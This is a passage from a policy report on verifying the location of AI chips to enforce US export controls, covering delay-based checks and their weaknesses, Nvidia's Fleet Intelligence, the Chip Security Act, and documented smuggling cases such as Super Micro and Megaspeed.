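This favours the enforcer, because a smuggler needs a chip in China to seem close to a landmark in Malaysia or Japan. Adding delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, until that area includes China. IAPS therefore suggests setting a maximum reply time. A chip that exceeds it fails the check, even if its owner blames a slow network.

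The advantage disappears if the checker uses the measured delays to estimate the chip's position instead of to set an upper limit on its distance from each landmark. An owner could then shift the estimate by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which Gill and colleagues moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km and avoided detection 74% of the time. This attack would fail against a strict upper limit, because adding delay can't make a chip in South Africa reply to a landmark in Canada within a few milliseconds.

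An owner can still delay every reply and blame the network. As when a ship switches off its AIS, the checker learns that something needs explaining but not what it is. The later IAPS note recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the pattern persists. This would filter out temporary congestion, but someone would have to visit the building to tell a deliberate delay from a permanently bad connection.

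### Faster lines and dishonest landmarks

Private fibre lines are one exception to the rule that owners cannot remove delay. They avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a distant chip can respond faster than calibration would predict. Brass and Aarne found that earlier research mostly assumed cheats would not have such lines, but both authors think governments and well-funded smugglers could get them.

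How much this matters depends on the distance. Suppose calibration in some region has found that signals effectively travel at 100 km per millisecond. A chip on a perfectly direct fibre line could then be twice as far away as the calibrated limit allows. But no private line can bring Shenzhen within 17 ms of Johor, so over such distances faster lines can't fool a checker who accepts only replies that beat the absolute limit. Almost no chip actually in Gdańsk could meet that standard, so the checker there would have to accept some risk of evasion or use another method.

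Someone who took over a landmark could do more damage, because its clock would no longer be trustworthy. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be most exposed to tampering, although they would also give the best measurements there. Sheng and colleagues designed their method to stay accurate when a limited share of landmarks report false measurements. A simpler precaution is to require fast replies to at least two separately controlled landmarks, so that one false clock is not enough to verify a chip's location.

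### Locating the key and locating the chip

The signal delay measures the distance to whatever signed the reply, so the method locates the secret key. It locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. The same weak link between an identity and a physical object let the *Subblic* sail as the *Hai Zhou 168*.

A smuggler can't make a distant chip seem close by placing an ordinary computer near the landmark to relay messages, because the computer would have to forward each challenge to the chip and wait for the signature, which would delay the reply. If the computer had a copy of the chip's key, however, it could sign at once, and no timing measurement would reveal that the chip was somewhere else.

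The server's design creates a related risk. Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's main processor, or CPU, communicates with the landmark for them. The later IAPS note says that the CPU must only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed, and must not be able to copy the chip's key or use it remotely. In the note's own design, the landmark first authenticates the chip over an encrypted connection and then times a series of pings. If the CPU answered those pings without the AI chip, the timing would locate only the CPU. Requiring the chip to sign every timed challenge would prevent this, but would make the processing time longer and possibly less predictable. Newer products that put both processors close together also reduce the risk.

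It is less certain how hard a key is to extract. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores its key on the chip, in a very small area that is hard to reach. Extraction would take highly specialised tools, which a determined government might have. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider the threat serious enough to propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of by stored keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term, and versions with strong protection against tampering as still needing research.

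If every chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants a thousand chips to pass has to extract a thousand keys without ruining the chips. It would be easier to keep the chips from answering at all. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks begin only once somebody has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so the checks cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

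## Trials and deployments of chip location checks

Engineers have tried a delay-based check on Nvidia's H100 GPU, and Nvidia's location software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act. There is still little public evidence on how well these checks work against an owner trying to defeat them.

### The H100 prototype

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100 chips. The demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, which runs a customer's program on Google's machines in a region the customer chooses. Renting existing servers could be quicker and cheaper than setting up the 100 to 500 new ones that IAPS proposed, but the checker then has to trust Google about where the servers are.

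The demonstration suggests that a GPU already on the market can answer a timed challenge. Transformer does not report how accurately the test located the chips, or whether anyone tried to cheat. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, puts the accuracy of the general method at about 50 miles (80 km). That is probably too optimistic except where there is a landmark in the same city, given how wide the limits were in the tests by Sheng and colleagues.

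A more useful trial would put GPUs in known places and pay a hostile team to make them seem to be elsewhere, using private fibre lines, relays and copied keys. The organisers could then publish the share of true locations that failed the check and the share of false locations that passed. Enforcers would need both figures to know how much to trust a pass or a failure.

### Identifying a chip by its physical behaviour

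Copying a key is the hardest of these attacks to detect, because timing checks cannot reveal it. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Tee and Happel proposed replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in the physical behaviour of an individual GPU. SynMax recognised the repainted tanker *Tasca* in a similar way.

In small-scale tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. How much a perfect score means depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is

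(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of a perfect score in *n* trials falls below 5% only when the error rate *e* is more than about 3/*n*. A perfect score in 30 trials is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, and a perfect score in 300 trials with an error rate of 1%. If a checker tested 100,000 GPUs, a 1% error rate would produce about 1,000 mistakes in every round. "Up to" 100% also means that 100% was the best result, so the method may have done worse under other conditions.

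A larger test would have to include many GPUs of the same model, because those are the ones a smuggler would swap for one another. It would also have to repeat the measurements months later, after the chips had aged and their owners had changed the cooling or updated the firmware, because if fingerprints drift, chips that were never swapped would fail the check.

Fingerprints would also have to work with the timing check. If measuring a fingerprint takes a second, the checker can learn almost nothing about distance from the reply time, since a signal can cross the world and return in far less than that. The checker could time a quick signed reply and take the fingerprint separately, but would then need to show that both came from the same chip. Someone trustworthy would also have to record each fingerprint before the chip left the factory, or a smuggler could enrol the wrong one. Fingerprinting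 is a promising answer to key theft but needs much more testing.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own software is much further along. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would be an optional update and would use the security features that let a GPU prove its identity. It would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* says Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after the H100.

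Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, that month. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service that is also available as an open-source project. Customers can use it to see where their GPUs are around the world, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically. Most of this has nothing to do with export controls, so a company with thousands of GPUs has a reason to install the software even if it doesn't care about smuggling, such as finding out which ones are overheating.

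On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said it would keep visiting customer sites after delivery. It did not give a start date or a penalty for customers that refuse. Nor did it say whether the tool now sets a strict upper limit on distance or only estimates a position, which is easier to manipulate.

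Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, a few per cent at most of the millions Nvidia has sold. Smugglers took more chips than that to China in 2024 alone, about 140,000 according to an estimate cited by CAIS Action Fund. The customers who own the covered GPUs chose to install the software, so they are probably among the buyers least likely to divert chips.

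The new requirement should extend the checks to some riskier customers. But it applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler can avoid it by buying through a distributor or a shell company that never runs a cloud service. The number of GPUs covered will therefore be a poor measure of progress. A better measure would be the share of advanced GPUs shipped to each high-risk country that have responded to a location check since they arrived.

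### Who runs the servers and sees the results

Under the design reported in December 2025, Nvidia's servers measure the delay. The customer sees the results and can show them to BIS in an audit. Nvidia therefore supplies the chip, the software and the servers that check the chip's location, and BIS has no independent measurement.

This arrangement is practical because Nvidia issues the certificates that identify its GPUs, knows which ones it has made, and can send customers software updates. Publishing the code also lets outsiders check it for hidden functions. But Nvidia has the conflict of interest that led CSET to prefer a third party. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

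A cheaper safeguard would be to let BIS, or a contractor, run a few landmark servers of its own. These servers could challenge a random sample of the same GPUs, and BIS could compare the results with Nvidia's. If the two sets of results regularly differed on which chips had passed, BIS would know that it could not rely on Nvidia's.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

A supplier can change its own policy at any time, so members of Congress want a legal requirement. The House version of the Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On 28 June its sponsor offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

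The June text would make the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. Commerce could accept any of the following:

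- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular confirmations, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as delay-based checks in Malaysia and an American cloud company's own confirmation in Germany. It could also comply with the act without requiring delay-based checks anywhere. A company's own confirmation is an option only if the company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Even then, it resembles a ship's report of its own position, and its value would depend on whether anyone checked the company's count.

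The deadlines are longer than in the original bill, and some duties are now optional. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the May 2025 version with the one the House committee approved in March 2026. The table adds the June text to that comparison.

| Step | May 2025 version | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
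| Set rules for reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year, but Commerce may leave the duty out |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Require stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the act becomes law. Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. In the June text, those recommendations limit what Commerce can require, whereas the March version asked for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if they unduly harmed American competitiveness and it met further conditions on national security and foreign competition. It would first have to consult other departments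 and notify Congress.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that lawmakers moved in July to attach three export control measures, including this one, to the defence bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include the three measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the combined text could appear within days.

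The act is not yet law, and the final wording may differ from the June text. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a much better chance of passing as part of one than it would alone. Another of the three measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which could increase demand for the smuggled chips that location checks are meant to detect.

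### Who would keep a chip registry

A checker can tell that a chip is in China without knowing who owns it, but needs a chip registry to notice subtler problems. For example, if a Malaysian company's chips are found in Thailand, the checker can't tell that they have moved without the registry. The checker also needs the registry to identify chips that should have responded to a location check but didn't.

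The June text allows but does not require Commerce to keep such a record, with the location and current user of each chip. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and perhaps with verifying future AI treaties.

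Each chipmaker could instead keep its own list, or an independent body could keep one for all of them. Chipmakers have the serial numbers and keys but often lose track of the buyers after the first sale. BIS can compel companies to report later sales, but it has few staff to check the reports. An independent body could specialise in this work, as IHS Markit did with IMO numbers, but it would have to check the chips as well as the paperwork to avoid the same frauds.

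The hardest part of keeping a chip registry, whoever does it, will be recording changes. Owners resell GPUs, move them between buildings, send them for repair and eventually scrap them. If updates are slow, chips whose owners follow the rules will keep appearing in the wrong place, and investigators will learn to ignore the warnings. If anyone can update an entry without proof, a smuggler can register a chip's new location before the check. A reasonable compromise would be to require both seller and buyer to confirm a transfer, and the chip to respond to a check from its new location within a set time.

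Older chips will be a gap in any registry. The June text covers chips that companies export or transfer after the rules take effect, so it seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay with the same owner. Nvidia could add some of them through a software update if their owners agreed to install it.

### Is the technology untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said Nvidia never put that in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

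Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he supports the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with him that the technology to track chips was readily available. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying publicly that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Since then, Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence and recommended it for government audits, so the claim that location checks are infeasible is hard to defend.

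A better objection is that the checks are untested. Trade groups want them validated at the scale of a worldwide deployment before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund replies that this is circular, because nobody can validate a worldwide system without deploying it. Commerce could avoid the problem by starting with a few high-risk countries, as the June text allows, and publishing the error rates before extending the requirement. Fleet Intelligence could supply some of those figures now, though we would learn more from it about false alarms among honest customers than about smugglers.

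### Would location checks create a security risk?

In May 2025, Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned in Tech Policy Press that chips that "call home" would give attackers a new target, and that a tracking system could expose the locations of sensitive facilities. China's government also raised security concerns that summer, when it summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

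CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would not read a customer's data or control the chip, and that chipmakers already collect more revealing information, such as power use. This addresses the fear of spying through delay-based checks well, but it answers Hoefer less fully, because a registry of every advanced chip's location would attract spies even if the chips were secure. Keeping exact addresses with the chipmakers, and giving BIS only the country and the result of each check, would reduce that risk but slow investigations.

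Customers also fear a kill switch, which would let someone disable their chips remotely. The June text of the act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. That clause does not ban either one, although CAIS Action Fund says the act explicitly forbids a kill switch. Foster's first proposal, reported by Reuters in 2025, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Foreign buyers therefore have some grounds to suspect that location checks will lead to remote control, although neither a delay-based check nor the current bill needs a kill switch. Replacing the act's clause on kill switches with a plain ban would be an easy way to reassure buyers.

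### The burden on honest buyers

Hoefer's other objection is that honest companies would pay for the system while smugglers found ways around it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, made a similar complaint to Martin about the licences the United States now requires for exports there. He said customers who had already passed background checks faced more compliance requirements, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

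The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally offered buyers something in return for location checks. Its findings suggest that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June text asks Commerce only for recommendations on such changes. If BIS keeps the licence requirements and adds location checks, honest buyers will have a new duty and no benefit. Some might then turn to Huawei's chips, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

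A fair test of the burden would compare the hours buyers spend on checks and the days it takes to get a licence, before and after location checks are introduced. The software is free, so the larger costs will probably be staff time, inspections and investigating false alarms.

### Chips that do not answer

Every location check has to handle chips that don't respond. Hoefer pointed out that owners can easily disable a ping, and he was right about that. The checker's next step should depend on why the chip didn't respond.

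A chip that has answered for months and then stops is the easiest to investigate, because the registry shows its owner and last location. But brief faults will be common. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, and 1% of the honest ones fail to answer on any given day. If smugglers have also taken 100 chips offline, only about one in eleven silent chips is smuggled. If 95% of the faults end within a week, around 50 honest chips and all 100 smuggled ones will still be silent after that week, so two in three of the remaining silent chips will be smuggled. Welch and colleagues similarly ignored AIS gaps shorter than 12 hours.

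The owner should therefore have a short, fixed time to repair the connection or explain the fault. After that, the company running the checks should report the chip to BIS, and an inspector should ask to see it. If the owner refuses, suppliers could withhold new chips until the missing ones are found. The March version of the act made it compulsory to report failed checks after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the June text, the final rule "may" include this duty but does not have to. Without it, the act would not require a company that noticed a failed check to tell anyone.

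Some data centres are cut off from outside networks for security. CAIS Action Fund notes that they could use audits or company confirmations instead. The owner should have to arrange this exemption before the chips stop responding, since a later excuse is much harder to verify. An auditor could bring a portable device to challenge each GPU directly, which would prove more than reading the serial numbers on the cases.

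Before the registry removes a broken or scrapped chip from its list, the owner should return the chip or show it to an inspector. If an email were enough, reporting a chip as scrapped would be the simplest way to smuggle it. The registry should also keep the chip's old identity and raise an alarm if a chip using that identity ever responds to a location check, as a port should when a "zombie ship" arrives using the identity of a scrapped ship.

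Chips in transit or storage have no power and cannot respond to a location check. Even the delay-based option in the act would make a GPU signal its location only when it comes online, according to Newsroom America. The seller should therefore register a delivery address for these chips and a date by which each one will first respond. Grunewald told Transformer that the shell companies smugglers use tend to disappear once they have shipped the chips on, so the deadline needs to be short, perhaps a few weeks after delivery. If a buyer wants to store the chips for longer, someone other than the buyer should count them in the warehouse.

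## How AI chips have been smuggled

Very few AI chips have had to pass a location check so far, so smugglers have had little reason to learn to cheat one. They have deceived people instead, including sellers' compliance staff, customs officers and government inspectors. American prosecutions and press investigations describe how they did it. Many details are still allegations, although a few of the accused have pleaded guilty.

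### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the men deceived the company.

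Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those four counts, but it does not prove the case against Liaw and Chang or every figure in the indictment.

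In the prosecutors' account, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", posed as the final customer. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives which servers to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Super Micro's compliance team received false documents stating that Company-1 was using the servers itself.

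Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice gives an amount diverted only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors accuse Liaw and Chang of working to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

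Prosecutors say the conspirators also filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to show Super Micro's auditors, who inspected some of them in August 2025. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded them using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

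The stickers served the same purpose as a borrowed IMO number. An inspector who only compared them with a list would have found a match. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and check company representatives against names submitted in advance. Asking a few GPUs for a signed reply would have exposed the replicas immediately, because replicas have no secret key to sign with.

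They also propose asking a buyer, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip. They rate this as highly effective, though no export control agency uses it yet. A smuggler could keep a few real chips in the warehouse but would not know which one an inspector would request.

A delay-based location check would have helped less directly. Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, so a lack of replies would have looked normal unless each chip had a deadline for its first reply. Someone outside Super Micro would still have needed to see the missed deadlines, because the company's own staff had been suspicious enough to stop shipments, but prosecutors say senior colleagues worked to overrule them.

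### False labels and hidden trackers

Other smugglers allegedly disguised the chips themselves. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) describes a network that ran through a Houston company and several American warehouses. Prosecutors say its members replaced the Nvidia labels on H100 and H200 chips with labels for a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", and tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth to China. The Houston company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were in custody in December 2025, and the Department of Justice (2025) says the complaints against them are only allegations.

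In a separate case in California, prosecutors accuse Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through a company, ALX Solutions. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that some of the chips allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore. The Department of Justice cites a falsely labelled shipment from December 2024 and a $1 million payment from a company in China. The payment was a clue to the real customer, but a location check would not have recorded it.

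US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters report carried by Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). BusinessDay's full reprint describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had used trackers on chips, or when they started.

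A hidden tracker works while a chip is in transit and unpowered, when delay-based checks cannot work. Because the smuggler has not agreed to carry it, the tracker is closer to an independent observation than to a cooperative signal, but only until the smuggler finds it. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and an affidavit in the California case quotes a message telling Yang to look for one carefully. Someone who found a tracker could leave it in a Malaysian warehouse, where it would keep reporting the approved address.

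### The routes that C4ADS mapped

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found and chose to pursue. For *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026) instead searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. The trade data show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

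C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. That figure covers everything the company imported, and C4ADS does not show that the hardware went to China. Adding it to the other two amounts would therefore not give a smuggling total.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The $13.4 million that C4ADS found over three years is less than 3% of what prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants alone diverted in a few weeks.

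### Megaspeed and its change of owner

In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced that it would extend its licence requirement to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, a holding company belonging to Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang, transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) takes this timeline from the *New York Times* and notes that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience of running data centres. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

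Suppliers could still ship it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because on paper it was a Singapore company. The change resembles a tanker's change of flag, which alters the rules that apply to the ship but not the ship itself. Investigators have not established whether the owners made the change to come under different rules.

Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the contracts at US$13.3 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this figure includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it is not a total for hardware purchases. Two of the largest entries are deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for computing systems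 from Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Some of Megaspeed's largest hardware orders went to Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. These orders included $578 million for 2,362 servers with H100 chips and $804 million for 249 of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled or who used the equipment.

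The GB300 order is dated July 2025. A month earlier, American and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia had put it on an internal "no sell" list, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). McGuire says Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers after that, possibly including Aivres. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the controls did not cover sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States.

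American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion and also blacklisted Apex. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and the company denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

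Four days after the blacklisting, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that restricted chips were in a data centre linked to her. The evidence came from loan documents. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian version of the original Bloomberg report, the Shanghai company Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and regulatory filings gave the rack's serial number. Another company at the site had described a server with Blackwell chips when it took out a loan.

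Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to ordinary business. The filings are strong evidence that a restricted rack reached Shanghai, but they do not show that Megaspeed bought or sent it. Loan filings may also be a useful place to look for smuggled chips, since a company that wants to borrow against its hardware has to tell the lender what it owns.

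### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Both statements concern what Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if many of its chips ended up in China.

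*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, under questioning, Huang accepted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. But he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending them to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, which he said began in late 2024, about a year after Nvidia certified Megaspeed. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive.

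Nvidia's beliefs matter legally. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip designers and server makers are responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. But warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company may not deliberately avoid finding out. Investigators will have to decide whether Megaspeed's small bank balance and sudden change of owner were warning signs that Nvidia ignored.

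### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a direct count of the chips smuggled into China. Estimates put the number at about 140,000 for 2024 and more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. If both are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but they may not count chips in the same way.

The known cases offer a rough check. Megaspeed's records list servers with H100 or H200 chips at about $244,000 each. Such servers normally contain eight GPUs, so each GPU costs about $30,500, close to the average price of the 56 chips in the Chinese purchasing records. At that price, the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted about 17,000 GPUs in a few weeks, in servers worth $510 million. All of Company-1's purchases would include about 82,000 GPUs, and the Houston shipments about 5,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of Company-1's servers contained the more expensive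 B200.

Even if every server that Company-1 bought went to China, these cases and the C4ADS shipments would account for fewer than 90,000 chips, or about a fifth of the larger estimate. The total depends on how much smuggling investigators have missed. If *K* is the number of smuggled chips in known cases and *f* is the share of all smuggled chips that those cases represent, then

total = *K* / *f*

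With *K* at 88,000, the total is about 180,000 if the known cases are half of all smuggling, and 880,000 if they are a tenth. *K* is uncertain too. Counting only the $510 million from the Super Micro case would reduce it to about 23,000, and the total would then reach 450,000 only if the known cases were about 5% of all smuggling.

Megaspeed adds to the uncertainty. Its $4.6 billion of imports would amount to about 150,000 GPUs at the same price, more than all the prosecuted cases combined, but nobody has publicly shown how many, if any, went to China. An estimate of 450,000 is plausible but too uncertain to use as a baseline for judging whether new enforcement measures work.

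### How the tactics compare with those of ships

The table pairs tactics that tanker operators have used with their closest equivalents for chips. "Documented" means public records show the tactic's use, "alleged" means prosecutors or investigators have accused someone of using it, and "predicted" means researchers expect it but the cases above contain no example.

| Ship tactic | Chip tactic | Status for chips | What a delay-based check would show |
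|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off AIS | Keeping chips offline | Predicted | Silence, which a registry could flag |
| Broadcasting a false position | Manipulating the reply delay | Predicted | A failed check if the owner adds delay; possibly a false pass if the owner has a faster line |
| Borrowing another ship's IMO number | Putting real serial numbers on replica servers | Alleged | No reply from the replicas |
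| Borrowing another ship's IMO number | Copying a chip's secret key | Predicted | A false pass if the copy is near the landmark |
| Transferring oil between ships | Reselling chips through third countries | Documented | Failure or silence once the chips are due to reply |
| Changing flag | Buying through new shell companies | Alleged | A pass if the chips stay at the approved site |

Two of the alleged tactics have some stronger evidence behind them. Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the case involving the replica servers. Megaspeed's change of owner is on record, and only its purpose is disputed.

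All three predicted tactics are ways to defeat a location check. Smugglers have not yet needed them, so their absence from the known cases is weak evidence of how difficult they are. Like tanker operators, chip smugglers would probably start by going silent, the easiest option, and try to copy keys only if going silent meant losing future supplies.

Location checks would still have helped in some of the known cases. The rack in Shanghai, for example, would have failed a check or not responded, and either result would have given investigators a serial number to trace back through its sellers. But if Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia, as its paperwork said, they would have passed every check, even if the company was a front for Chinese customers. To discover that, investigators would have had to look into who owned Megaspeed, who paid for the chips and who was renting them.

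## Trade statistics and satellite images as outside checks on chips

Radar can find ships whose crews broadcast nothing, but no sensor can find chips inside a building in the same way. Chips do cross borders, where customs officers record shipments, and they need power and cooling equipment that is visible from outside. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to estimate how much computing power China has and how much of it smugglers supplied. The estimates suggest that smuggling is extensive, but they are too rough to locate any particular chip.

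### A $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia and China

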